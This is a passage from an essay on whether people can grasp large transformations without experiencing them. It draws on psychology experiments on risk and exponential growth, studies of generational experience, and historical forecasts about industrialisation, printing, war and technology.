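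The third row is the most relevant to disasters. Only 36% of the students who had read about a 10% risk of losing 32 points took that risk, but 72% of those who had sampled the buttons did. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the second. This fits the idea that people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight, while people who learn from descriptions give them too much. Psychologists call this difference in choices the *description-experience gap*.

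The main cause is that the students took small samples. They pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times for each gamble. In the fifth problem, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the prize of 32. Even people who take larger samples tend to see rare events too seldom. Suppose that 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which the rare outcome has a probability of 10%. On average they will see it twice, but about 285 will see it exactly twice, 323 more often, and 392 once or not at all. So even if everyone reasons correctly from what they saw, more people will underestimate the probability than overestimate it.

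Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular childhood vaccination. The doctor knows the same statistic, but has also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. A doctor who has vaccinated 2,000 children has an 87% chance of never having seen one.

Later research found a smaller gap. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled 80 data sets, in which 4,400 people made 45,239 choices from experience and 2,208 people made 31,353 choices from descriptions. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a safe option and a risky one, and by the same measure it almost disappeared when both options were risky. Small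 samples again explained most of the gap. When people could decide when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. But some of the gap remained even when researchers had practically eliminated sampling error, so people may also weigh a probability differently when they have experienced it.

This evidence is about how well people grasp scale, and it counts against the idea that people always learn better from experience than from description. The effect of experience depends heavily on what people happen to see. The Technion students who saw a rare bad outcome less often than expected chose the gamble containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw it at least as often as expected.

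A human lifetime provides only a small sample of large technological changes. If one came every 300 years on average, a person who lived to 80 would have about a 77% chance of never seeing one. Someone who relied only on personal experience would then tend to ignore the possibility. The comparison with gambles is loose, however, because a button in the laboratory has the same odds on every press, while technology can change the odds of later events.

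### Underestimating exponential growth

Forecasts of technological change often involve exponential growth, in which a quantity is multiplied by the same factor in every period. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few values of an exponentially growing series and asked for a later one. They reported that it was common for two-thirds of participants to give answers below 10% of the correct value.

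*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), a follow-up, uses a pollution index as an example. It stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. What will it be in 1980? The figures are rounded values of

$$y=e^{x},\qquad x=1,2,\dots,5$$

where $e$ is about 2.718, so the index grows by that factor every year. In 1980, $x$ is 10, and the answer is $e^{10}\approx22{,}026$.

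Most people guess far less. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), by Wagenaar and Timmers, people answer as if the series grew by a constant factor that is too small. For a series $y=e^{bx}$, the correct factor is $e^{b}$, and people behave as if it were

$$\alpha e^{\beta b}$$

with $\alpha$ at or slightly above 1 and $\beta$ usually below 0.2. In the pollution example $b$ is 1. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, a person would act as if the index grew by a factor of 1.22 a year and would predict

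$$148.4\times e^{0.2\times5}\approx403$$

for 1980, which is less than 2% of the correct answer. People therefore see that the quantity will go on growing, but they badly misjudge how much. As the title of the 1978 paper indicates, giving them more data points doesn't help.

People made smaller errors when the same growth was presented as a decreasing series. The 1977 follow-up also tested an inverted index, which fell from 22,026 in 1971 to 403 in 1975, and the correct answer for 1980 was 3. A forecaster could, for example, describe how quickly the cost of a calculation is falling instead of how quickly the number of calculations per dollar is rising.

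People also estimate exponential growth better when they are given a doubling time instead of a daily growth rate. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) asked people how many cases of an infectious disease there would be after a period of rapid spread. The correct figures imply a starting point of 974 cases and a period of 30 days. One group of 115 people was told that cases grew by 26% a day. Their median answer was 15,000, and the correct answer was 999,253. (Adding 26% of the original number each day would give about 8,600.) A second group, of 111 people, was told that cases doubled every three days, which is nearly the same rate. Their median answer was 256,000, which is about a quarter of the correct number but 17 times the first group's median.

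Hamann (2022) argues in *On getting it right by being wrong* that the 1975 experiment was flawed even though its conclusion turned out to be right. This makes the newer results more important.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to test people who were living through exponential growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases in the United States on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated growth over the period by 45.7% on average. Although they were surrounded by news of the epidemic and the question was about the past, their estimates rose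 in something close to a straight line, more so among conservatives than liberals.

In the second study, some participants first read three sentences warning them about this mistake and telling them that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates became more accurate, and they supported social distancing more than people who had not read the warning. It isn't clear how much of this came from the warning and how much from the doubling time, because the control group received neither.

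The third study avoided that problem. Everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them first had to make four intermediate estimates, three days apart. If cases kept doubling every three days, they would grow 32-fold in 15 days, and each intermediate step would only require doubling the last number. People who took these steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who went straight to the answer, and they were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. Higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, because epidemics slow down, and even a person who can extrapolate perfectly has to judge when the growth will stop.

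It is less clear whether living through exponential growth makes people better at recognising it. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that everyday experience with growth processes made no difference. Gideon Keren (1983) compared Canadians, who were used to low inflation, with Israelis, who had experienced very high inflation. Lammers and colleagues cite his work as evidence that such experience makes people more receptive to corrective information. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, replied that Keren had used the wrong mathematical model and that another fitted his data better. The evidence that a short explanation helps people grasp this aspect of scale is therefore stronger than the evidence that years of experience do.

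### What people learn from the times they live through

Laboratory studies last an hour or so, but economists have studied the effects of experience over whole lifetimes by comparing generations. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 and found that people who had lived through poor stock market returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares, and more pessimistic about future returns. The comparison controlled for age and survey year, so the result doesn't simply reflect older people's caution or general pessimism after a crash.

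Malmendier and Nagel's model gives each person an average of the returns since their birth, with more weight on recent years. In a simple version, the weight on the return $k$ years ago for a person aged $a$ is

$$w_k=\frac{a-k}{\sum_{j=1}^{a-1}(a-j)}$$

The last ten years then carry 56% of the weight for a 30-year-old and 31% for a 60-year-old. Suppose shares returned nothing in the last ten years and 8% a year before that. The weighted average return is about 3.5% a year for the 30-year-old and about 5.5% for the 60-year-old. Both could look up the same stock market history, but each gives extra weight to the part they lived through.

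*Learning from Inflation Experiences* (2016) found the same pattern for prices, using 57 years of data from a survey of American consumers. Younger people changed their expectations more than older people when inflation rose or fell unexpectedly. In the late 1970s, when inflation was high, young adults expected more of it than older people, who also remembered long periods of stable prices. Inflation fell sharply in the early 1980s. Living through the 1970s had taught young people about high inflation, but it had also made them more likely to think it was normal.

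This result is compatible with the experiments with gambles, in which experience led people to neglect rare events. Most students in those experiments had seen too few of the rare events, while people who lived through the Depression had seen one for years. Both results are consistent with people relying heavily on what they have seen themselves. Someone who has lived through one technological transformation might therefore overestimate how much the next will resemble it.

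Floods give some of the best evidence for the importance of experience. In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (2019), Václav Fanta, Miroslav Šálek and Petr Sklenicka studied 1,293 settlements founded over nine centuries in the basin of the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. For about a generation after each of the seven extreme floods in that period, people founded new settlements in safer places. In the second generation, they began to build closer to the river again. The researchers conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses.

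This result bears on whether people grasped the scale of the flood, because it concerns what they did rather than what they could recite. The witnesses' descendants may well have known that there had been a flood, but the researchers could observe only where people built. Land beside a river is useful for mills, trade and fishing, so some of the later settlers may have understood the danger and accepted it. If the researchers' explanation is right, hearing about a disaster from a grandparent who survived it changes behaviour more than inheriting the story does. That fits Gilbert's finding that people can use someone else's experience, but it also suggests that the lesson can fade once no witnesses are left to describe what happened.

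### Simulating a technology before it exists

*The science fiction science method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025, *Nature*) proposes a way to study experiences that, unlike those in the studies above, nobody has had yet. Researchers simulate a future technology, randomly assign participants to different versions of it, and measure what they think and do.

The article starts from the *Collingridge dilemma*. When a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily but know little about its effects. By the time they know the effects, they have built habits, laws and businesses around the technology, and changing it is much harder. One response is to keep regulation flexible enough to follow events. Another is to predict the effects earlier, and Rahwan and colleagues want to use experiments to help do this. Most existing work on speculative technologies uses expert opinion and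 written scenarios, and Rahwan and colleagues would like to add measurements. They quote a remark that good science fiction should predict "not the automobile but the traffic jam". In forecasts of AI, the automobile corresponds to a capability and the traffic jam to an effect.

Simulations vary in realism. The simplest is a written description, or *vignette*, such as a list of possible risks of nanotechnology from which participants choose the one they most want to avoid. The next level adds pictures or other media, and the one after that uses virtual or augmented reality. A physical simulation of one situation is more elaborate still. In one experiment, participants took orders from a robot boss that blinked and moved its neck automatically while a hidden experimenter made its decisions. The most elaborate simulations recreate a whole environment. At the Mars Desert Research Station, for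 example, volunteers live in isolation as if they were on another planet.

People who read a short vignette fill in the missing details themselves, sometimes from films or novels, so different participants respond to different technologies. More realism helps with this, but a detailed simulation contains more of the experimenters' guesses about the future, and participants may respond to what they think the experimenters expect.

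The best-known examples are studies of driverless cars, some by the same three researchers. From 2016 onwards, participants read about accidents in which a car could not avoid hitting somebody, but its course determined who would be spared. As citizens, they wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as potential buyers they wanted cars that put passengers first. The *Moral Machine*, a website with illustrated dilemmas of this kind, then collected more than 40 million decisions from people around the world, which differed between cultures. Later studies used virtual reality to put participants inside the situation.

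Rahwan and colleagues credit this research with influencing public debate, policy recommendations and some legislation. That is evidence that the research was useful, but it doesn't show that participants' answers predicted how people behave around real driverless cars. Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2024, so researchers can now begin to check. But a person who hails a taxi doesn't buy it or choose how it should behave in a crash, so riders haven't faced the conflict between citizen and buyer in the form the participants imagined.

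In a second group of studies, experimenters tested whether people would cooperate with machines that pursued their own interests. People played games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. They cooperated less with a well-meaning machine than with another person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. Few people dealt with autonomous software when researchers did this work about a decade earlier. Many do now, and Rahwan and colleagues regard the studies as a head start.

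### Where simulations go wrong

Rahwan and colleagues name three threats to the validity of these experiments. Participants may not behave as real users would, since people have trouble predicting their own emotions even in familiar situations. The technology may turn out differently from the simulation. About 20 years ago, researchers asked the public how they felt about using nanotechnology to enhance human thinking, but nanotechnology then developed in other directions. Society may also change, as it did when the pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers. Better simulations mainly address the first threat. For the other two, Rahwan and colleagues advise researchers to choose their topics carefully.

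They take their example of a bad topic from Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning*, in which supersonic flying cars let people move so freely that nation states collapse. The cars are far beyond present technology, so nobody knows what to simulate. States would take years or generations to collapse, which is too long for an experiment. The change would also affect so much of life that participants could not picture the people they were supposed to play.

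They therefore recommend technologies that exist at least as small prototypes, effects that appear soon, and changes of low or moderate size. Their past examples include text messaging, credit cards and in vitro fertilisation. They class steam power and electricity as "revolutionary", above that range. They expect AI to have very strong and possibly revolutionary effects, but want researchers to study it in manageable pieces, such as self-driving or medical triage. They advise against building experiments around its "most ambitious, civilization-changing scenarios". Transformative AI is such a scenario by definition, so they don't recommend using this method to study the whole transformation.

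A 2026 correspondence in *Nature* objected that new technologies change their users' values in unpredictable ways. This resembles the argument from techno-moral change, since participants bring present-day values to the simulation. The objection is hard to dismiss because the article's own examples include the contraceptive pill and the technology behind organ donation, both of which changed moral views. An experiment in 1955 could have described the pill convincingly to women and still recorded sexual morality as it was before the pill changed it.

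The first people to decide whether to ride in a driverless car will have roughly today's values, so a company or regulator can learn something about early adoption from an experiment. Experiments are a poorer guide to what those people's grandchildren will find acceptable, because their values may differ. Researchers could measure how fast values change by repeating the same experiment every few years as a technology spreads, but they would not learn where those values will end up.

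### When everyone is affected at once

An experiment changes something for a few people while conditions for everyone else stay the same. Suppose researchers give 100 translators an AI system that doubles the number of pages each can translate in a day. If they are paid by the page and can find enough work, their incomes roughly double too. If every translator in the country gets the same system, the price of a page will probably fall, and some translators may have to find other work. The researchers would have measured the effect on output correctly, but their income results would be badly misleading as a forecast. Trials of AI tools, including one the research organisation METR ran with software developers, can have the same limitation however carefully they are designed.

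A change that affects a whole society also leaves no comparison group. Malmendier and Nagel dealt with this by comparing people of different ages who answered the same survey in the same year. This method shows how generations differ, but not what they all learned equally from an event. Fanta and his colleagues could compare seven floods and many places, but someone studying how people adapt to an economy-wide transformation might have only one case.

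These designs also don't measure whether a society understands something that its members don't. Most people extrapolate exponential growth badly, but a government can employ someone to do the calculation, publish the result and act on it. Whether it does so depends on statistics, newspapers and politics, which studies of individual judgement leave out. Britain held its first census in 1801, so in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution even the government could only estimate the population.

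## What people understood during earlier transformations

People who doubt that anyone can understand a transformation without living through it often claim both that living through a change brings understanding and that nobody understands it beforehand. What people wrote during earlier transformations is evidence about both claims. The industrial revolution offers the most evidence because it lasted several generations and educated people argued about it throughout.

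### Why the economists expected growth to stop

The classical economists Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo lived in Britain during the industrial revolution, and all three ruled out prolonged growth. Smith taught at the University of Glasgow while James Watt, who later made the steam engine far more efficient, had a workshop there.

Wrigley sets out their reasoning in his VoxEU essay. It goes roughly like this:

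1. Production needs land, labour and capital. A country can keep adding labour and capital, but it can't add land.
2. Nearly everything comes from the land, including food, wool, leather and timber. Even metal does, because smelters burn charcoal.
3. To produce more, people therefore have to farm worse land or work the existing land harder, and each extra worker adds less than the one before.
4. Wages and profits fall as this goes on, until nobody has a reason to invest and growth stops.

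Economists call the end point of economic growth the *stationary state*. Smith expected wages and profits to be very low in a country that reached it, and Ricardo thought the laws of nature would make the situation permanent.

Suppose a worker needs 10 sacks of grain a year to live. A worker on the best field grows 20 sacks, and workers on the next three fields grow 16, 13 and 10. Nobody will farm a fifth, worse field, because it wouldn't feed its worker. The four workers grow 59 sacks and eat 40. In Ricardo's theory, the other 19 go to the landowners as rent, because farmers compete for the better fields until they make no more profit there than on the worst one. A better plough would raise every yield, but Malthus expected the population to grow until the worker on the worst field in use could again only just feed himself.

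The argument also fitted the historical record. In Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise* (2005), the historian of economics Roger Backhouse explains that the Dutch economy had advanced in the seventeenth century and faltered by the eighteenth, much as the theory implied. It was sensible for the economists to compare Britain with earlier economies, but Britain was about to depart from the pattern those economies had followed.

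They left out energy from coal. Plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in sunlight, and an economy that runs on muscle and firewood can't use more energy than its plants capture each year. Coal is plant growth stored over geological time. By 1800, according to Backhouse, Britain would have needed 15 million acres of woodland to replace its coal. At first, burning coal supplied only heat, but the steam engine turned heat into motion, so coal could also do the work of horses.

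The classical economists could see that coal was widely used. By the end of the seventeenth century, shipping it down the east coast to London occupied about half the tonnage of the merchant fleet. By Wrigley's figures, coal supplied 79% of the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the nineteenth century. When Ricardo published his main work in 1817, he may have lacked the concept of energy more than facts about coal. Physicists worked out the modern concept only in the 1840s and 1850s, so in 1817 nobody could add up coal, firewood and oats for horses in a single unit.

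In the chapter *The classical economists* (2016), Wrigley writes that lasting rapid growth seemed "an idle fancy" even in the decades that historians long regarded as the climax of the industrial revolution. Yet the classical economists had a good understanding of the kind of economy that Britain was leaving behind. Smith was right about how much towns contributed to growth, and Malthus saw that famine depended on the distribution of income as well as on the supply of food.

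### How much there was to notice

Perhaps the economists missed the transformation because there was so little to see. If income per head grows at a rate $g$ each year, then over 40 years, about the length of a working life, it rises by

$$(1+g)^{40}-1$$

At 0.4% a year, that is about 17%. The table applies the formula to Broadberry's estimates, with the recent growth of the richest economies for comparison.

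| Period | Growth in income per head, per year | Rise over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1700 to the 1750s | 0.19% | 8% |
| Britain, 1750s to 1800s | 0.44% | 19% |
| Britain, 1800s to 1850s | 0.74% | 34% |
| Richest economies, last 150 years | about 2% | about 121% |

Workers had even less to notice. Crafts (2020) reports in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that output per worker rose by 15.9% between 1770 and 1820, while what workers could buy with their earnings rose by 11.6%, or about 0.2% a year. The price of wheat could double within two years, as it did between 1798 and 1800, so nobody could have picked out so small a trend from a household's budget. Other historians find faster growth in earnings. The estimates Crafts lists for 1780 to 1840 range from 12% to 46.5%, but even the highest is only about 0.6% a year.

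Wages in Britain rose a little between 1770 and 1820, when population growth should have pushed them down by about 25%. The population grew by 1.13% a year, about three times as fast as in the previous 70 years. Crafts reports estimates that the earlier economy could have supported growth of slightly under 0.5% a year without a fall in wages. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) also attributes the slow rise in wages to population growth, and estimates that productivity growth increased from 2% a decade in the two centuries before 1800 to 5% a decade from 1810. A labourer whose wages had barely moved couldn't have known that they should have fallen by a quarter. Malthus could have worked this out from his theory if he'd had the figures.

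National averages also hide where the change was happening. On Broadberry's figures, industrial output grew by 3% a year between 1801 and 1851, a rate that more than triples output in 40 years. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, regard this faster industrial growth as the hallmark of the industrial revolution. A person in Manchester could see the change from the street, while a farmer in Sussex might have seen very little of it.

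Political change was much easier to notice than industrial change. *Hands hidden, change unseen* (Kennedy, 2001) reviews a study in which the historian Emma Rothschild tries to see the years from 1770 to 1820 as economic writers of the time saw them. The study mentions the French Revolution on page 2 and the industrial revolution, in passing, on page 44.

The industrial revolution shows that people can live through a slow transformation without recognising it. It is weaker evidence about a fast one. At 20% growth a year, the lower end of Cotra's definition of transformative AI, output would double in about four years, which would be very hard to miss.

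### Macaulay and Babbage

Some people expected the improvement to continue. In 1830 the politician and historian Thomas Babington Macaulay reviewed a book by Robert Southey, the poet laureate, who believed the country was rushing toward destruction. Both men had lived through the same recent decades. In his review, *Southey's Colloquies on Society*, Macaulay described the Britain of 1930 in terms that he said many people would think insane.

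He imagined fifty million people in "these islands". The census of 1931 counted 44.8 million in Great Britain, and the two parts of Ireland had counted about 4.2 million in 1926, so his figure was about 2% too high. He was lucky to have given only the total, because Great Britain's population had nearly tripled since 1831, while famine and emigration had cut Ireland's almost in half from 7.8 million. But he wasn't simply extending the trend, since the whole population would have reached about 90 million if it had kept growing at Great Britain's early nineteenth-century rate.

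In 1830, Thomas Macaulay predicted that people in Britain would be better fed, clothed and housed by 1930, and he was right. He also expected every house to have machines "constructed on principles yet undiscovered". In 1831, Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction, the principle behind generators and most electric motors. Macaulay was too early about "every house", though, because most British homes still had no electricity supply in 1930. He also said the national debt of his day would seem small enough to pay off in a year or two. It was about £800 million, roughly one year's government revenue in 1930, although by then the First World War had left a debt more than nine times as large.

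He was wrong about farming, which he expected to reach the summit of Ben Nevis. He also wrote that there would be no roads except railways and no travel except by steam, but by 1930 Britain had more than a million private cars. He got transport wrong because he assumed that the newest technology of 1830 would be used everywhere. His forecast about machines did well because he didn't say how they would work.

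Macaulay had no theory of why growth should continue, yet his forecast was much better than that of Ricardo, who had a much better theory. Macaulay thought that if someone had told the Parliament of 1720 about the wealth of 1830, its members would have believed it about as much as they believed *Gulliver's Travels*. He observed that people always admit things have improved up to their own time, yet hardly anyone expects improvement in the next generation, because whatever people are used to seems necessary to them. He hedged by adding "We prophesy nothing", and he gave no probabilities, so his forecast can't be given a Brier score.

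Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, spent about ten years visiting workshops and factories. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), he argued that manufacturing was closely tied to the exact sciences and that every further advance would need a closer tie. His argument is a fair description of the chemical and electrical industries that grew later in the century.

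Babbage also considered what might replace coal. He suggested the tides, and thought Icelanders might one day use their volcanoes and glaciers to liquefy gases and so sell power abroad. Iceland now exports a good deal of power, but in the form of aluminium, which it smelts with cheap electricity from rivers and hot rock. Babbage thought of power as separate from land, an idea missing from Ricardo's argument. His experience with a great many machines probably helped, but so did knowing enough physics to ask where their power came from.

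### When the industrial revolution got its name

Wrigley notes that the term "industrial revolution" came into common use only towards the end of the nineteenth century, and takes this as indirect evidence that people living through it didn't see what was happening. The term's history makes this evidence look weaker. According to Coleman's *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution* (1989), French writers were using it by the 1820s and 1830s, mostly as a figure of speech, and Friedrich Engels gave it its historical meaning in a German book of 1845. It caught on in Britain after 1884, when the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures were published under that title.

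Coleman suggests that the delay arose because "revolution" reminded English readers of the violence in France and "industry" still usually meant hard work. English writers had meanwhile described the change without naming it. In 1833 Peter Gaskell called the effect of steam-driven machinery on half the nation one of the most striking revolutions ever produced. Two years later Edward Baines compared the effect of the textile inventions on manufacturing with that of printing on literature. These men recognized a great upheaval in the textile districts, but that is different from foreseeing that incomes would keep rising for two centuries, which the classical economists had denied.

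Engels had not lived through the transformation. He arrived from Germany in November 1842, aged 22, to work in the Manchester office of his father's firm, and his book appeared less than three years later. He could compare England with another country, and he argued that the industrial revolution mattered as much there as the political revolution had in France. He grasped the scale of the change better than most people who had spent their lives in England, but he wrongly expected the workers to overthrow the social order. He also had a poor understanding of what came before. Coleman says that he took from other writers the idea of an idyllic countryside that machinery had suddenly destroyed.

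### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg was printing Bibles in Mainz by 1455. In March of that year Enea Silvio Piccolomini, the future Pope Pius II, wrote to a cardinal about some printed sheets. He admired the lettering, which was clear enough for the cardinal to read without his glasses, but did not discuss what cheap books might do to the Church.

Others considered the wider effects of printing. In 1471 Guillaume Fichet, who had helped bring the first press to Paris, praised Gutenberg's invention because it let people quickly write down whatever they said or thought and preserve it for posterity. In Venice at about the same time, a friar named Filippo de Strata wanted the authorities to suppress printing because he believed that cheap and careless editions were corrupting readers. In 1492 Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, urged monks to keep copying by hand, in a work he later had printed.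 He argued that parchment would last a thousand years and a printed paper book perhaps two hundred. Libraries still hold many paper books from the 1490s in good condition, so he underestimated how long they would last.

The most far-sighted reaction to the printing press may have come from Berthold von Henneberg, the Archbishop of Mainz. In 1485 he forbade printers to publish German translations without official approval, because he feared that ordinary readers would misunderstand religious texts. Martin Luther's quarrel with the Church began 32 years later, and printers spread it in cheap German pamphlets and then in a German Bible. Within about 30 years of the invention of the press, in the city where it was invented, Henneberg had identified the kind of trouble it would cause. But he thought a licensing system could handle it. He doesn't seem to have imagined that half of Europe might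 leave the Church, and perhaps nobody else did either.

In his *Novum Organum* of 1620, Francis Bacon wrote that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the whole state of the world, and that no empire, religious sect or star seemed to have had more influence on human affairs. He was writing 165 years after Gutenberg's Bible and had never known a world without printed books. He reached his judgement by comparing modern Europe with the ancients. His example supports the view that understanding comes after a transformation, but not that it comes from living through one.

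Elsewhere in the same book, Bacon imagines someone, before guns were invented, describing a device that could knock down strong walls from far away, without saying how it worked. He says engineers would have tried to build a more powerful catapult, and hardly anyone would have thought of an explosion. As with the longitude prize of 1714, people could have described the capability without knowing the mechanism.

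### People who described a new kind of war in advance

In three cases, people described a military transformation in some detail before it came. Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, published a six-volume study of future war in 1898. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government on the possibility of a uranium bomb. In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project, chaired by James Franck, wrote what is now called the Franck Report. It advised against dropping an atomic bomb on Japan without warning and proposed first demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island.

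| Forecast | What they got right | What they got wrong | What they knew instead of having experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloch, 1898 | Soldiers would dig in, frontal attacks would fail at enormous cost, and a long war would end in exhaustion, hunger and revolution | He hoped governments would see that such a war was suicidal, underestimated how long they could pay for one, and didn't foresee tanks | The range and rate of fire of new weapons, casualty figures from the 1870s, and railway and food supply |
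| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | A plane could carry a bomb able to destroy the centre of a city, wind would spread its radioactive material, and the best defence would be the threat of a similar bomb | The amount of uranium needed and the method of separating it | Nuclear physics, which they used to calculate the size of the explosion |
| Franck Report, 1945 | America could not keep its monopoly, others might overcome its lead in three or four years, and an arms race would follow | They thought others could draw level in eight to ten years, but the Soviet arsenal took until the 1970s to match America's in number | How the bomb worked, and how much of the physics scientists abroad already knew |

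The largest numerical error was in the memorandum. A lump of uranium-235 will explode only if it is big enough for a chain reaction to sustain itself. Frisch and Peierls put the radius of the smallest such sphere at 2.1 cm and the density of uranium at 15 grams per cubic centimetre, so the mass was

$$M=\tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3\rho=\tfrac{4}{3}\pi\times2.1^3\times15\approx580\text{ grams}$$

The Frisch–Peierls memorandum estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 600 grams. The true critical radius is about 8.7 cm and the density about 19 grams per cubic centimetre, which gives roughly 52 kg. Mass depends on the cube of the radius, so underestimating the radius by a factor of about four accounted for most of the nearly 90-fold error in the mass. The memorandum was still right that a plane could carry the bomb, since a plane can carry 52 kg of uranium. But separating that much took the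 United States a far larger industrial effort than the memorandum had described.

The Frisch-Peierls memorandum was only partly right about radiation. It warned that anyone who entered the area, even days after the explosion, would die. At Hiroshima the bomb exploded about 600 metres above the ground, and most people who entered the city over the following days survived. An American test near the ground in 1954 was more like the memorandum's description, and contaminated a strip of the Pacific more than a hundred miles long.

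People with more experience often made worse predictions. Bloch had never commanded troops, and he died in 1902, before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Officers from several European armies watched that war, which was close to the one Bloch had described, and saw Japanese infantry take Russian trenches with terrible losses. Many concluded that a sufficiently determined attack could still succeed, which was nearly the opposite of Bloch's view. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. It tested one in August 1949, about four years after the Franck Report.

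The Franck Report argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. The surprise attack happened and no agreement followed, but this doesn't show whether the argument was right. The Soviet Union had started its own programme before Hiroshima, so demonstrating the bomb on an island instead might have made no difference.

These were mostly forecasts of what weapons could do, and they looked between four and sixteen years ahead. The forecasters could start from measurements, and their weakest claims were about how governments would respond. Even people who read accurate forecasts did not learn from them what the result would be like. Frisch and Peierls understood that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it, but a reader of their memorandum would not have learned what survivors of Hiroshima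 later described.

### Why the voices that were right are easier to find

Readers know about Bloch largely because he was right. Many people wrote about the next war in the 1890s, and most of their books are forgotten. If enough people make predictions, some will seem to have had foresight when they were only lucky.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 people publish forecasts of a coming change. Ten have real insight and a 50% chance of being right, and the other 990 are guessing, with a 2% chance each. On average, 5 of the insightful ones and about 20 of the guessers will be right. If someone later collects these 25 or so successful forecasts, only about one in five will have come from insight.

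People also edit the forecasts they remember. An American newspaper in the archive of DigitalNC (1930) printed Macaulay's passage in December 1930, the year he had named. A New Zealand paper kept by the National Library of New Zealand also quoted it but left out the farms on Ben Nevis, so its readers would have thought Macaulay a slightly better forecaster than he was.

Striking mistakes also survive, which is partly why people still quote what Trithemius said about paper. The three classical economists are a fairer sample of informed opinion, because they would be famous whatever they had predicted about growth, and all three were wrong about it. For the other writers, it helps to check every claim in a document, including the dull ones, and to ask whether the author's reasons turned out to be the ones that mattered. Bloch does fairly well on that test, since the firepower he had studied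 did drive armies into trenches.

A few good forecasts are enough to refute the claim that *nobody* can understand a transformation beforehand, but they can't show how often people succeed. To measure that, researchers have to choose forecasts without first checking how they turned out.

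## How past technology forecasts have scored

George Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) compared 1,556 predictions that Americans had published in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. The second category is generous, because a prediction without a deadline can be counted as on its way indefinitely. Wise was the only author, so the verdicts presumably rest on his own judgement.

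Forecasters' general technical expertise was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. If first-hand experience were the main thing a forecaster needs, an electrical engineer in 1900 should have predicted the future of electricity much better than a journalist, who had far less experience of it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so caution didn't help either.

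Wise also found that forecasts of a technology's effects were less accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it, but it could still be small.

### Forecasts about the telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied a single technology in more depth, comparing old forecasts of the telephone's effects on society with its actual effects. He thought the people building the telephone business had forecast best, because they asked who would pay for a service as well as whether it was technically possible. In 1878, when most telephones connected just two places, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors describing wires from homes, shops and factories to a central office, and further wires between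 cities. At about the same time, William Preece, the chief engineer of the British Post Office, understood the technology but misjudged the demand for it. He thought Britain had little need of the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys, a remark that Caslon Analytics' *forecasting* includes in a long list of bad predictions.

Bell had an advantage over most forecasters because he and his colleagues could make their predictions come true by building the network. The telephone also succeeded. In a similar study of a failed invention, the promoters would probably be the worst forecasters, so Pool's result doesn't overturn Wise's finding about experts.

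### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel judge the whole list, so he couldn't choose the forecasts that suited him.

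Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the procedure. Eight experts with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities rated each forecast independently on a five-point scale:

1. A remarkable prediction that had come true
2. A good prediction that had come true
3. Something that had not happened yet but might
4. Wrong
5. So wrong that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking

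About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning their average rating was 2 or lower. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the four best-rated forecasts. The four worst-rated included two about human hibernation and one about using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

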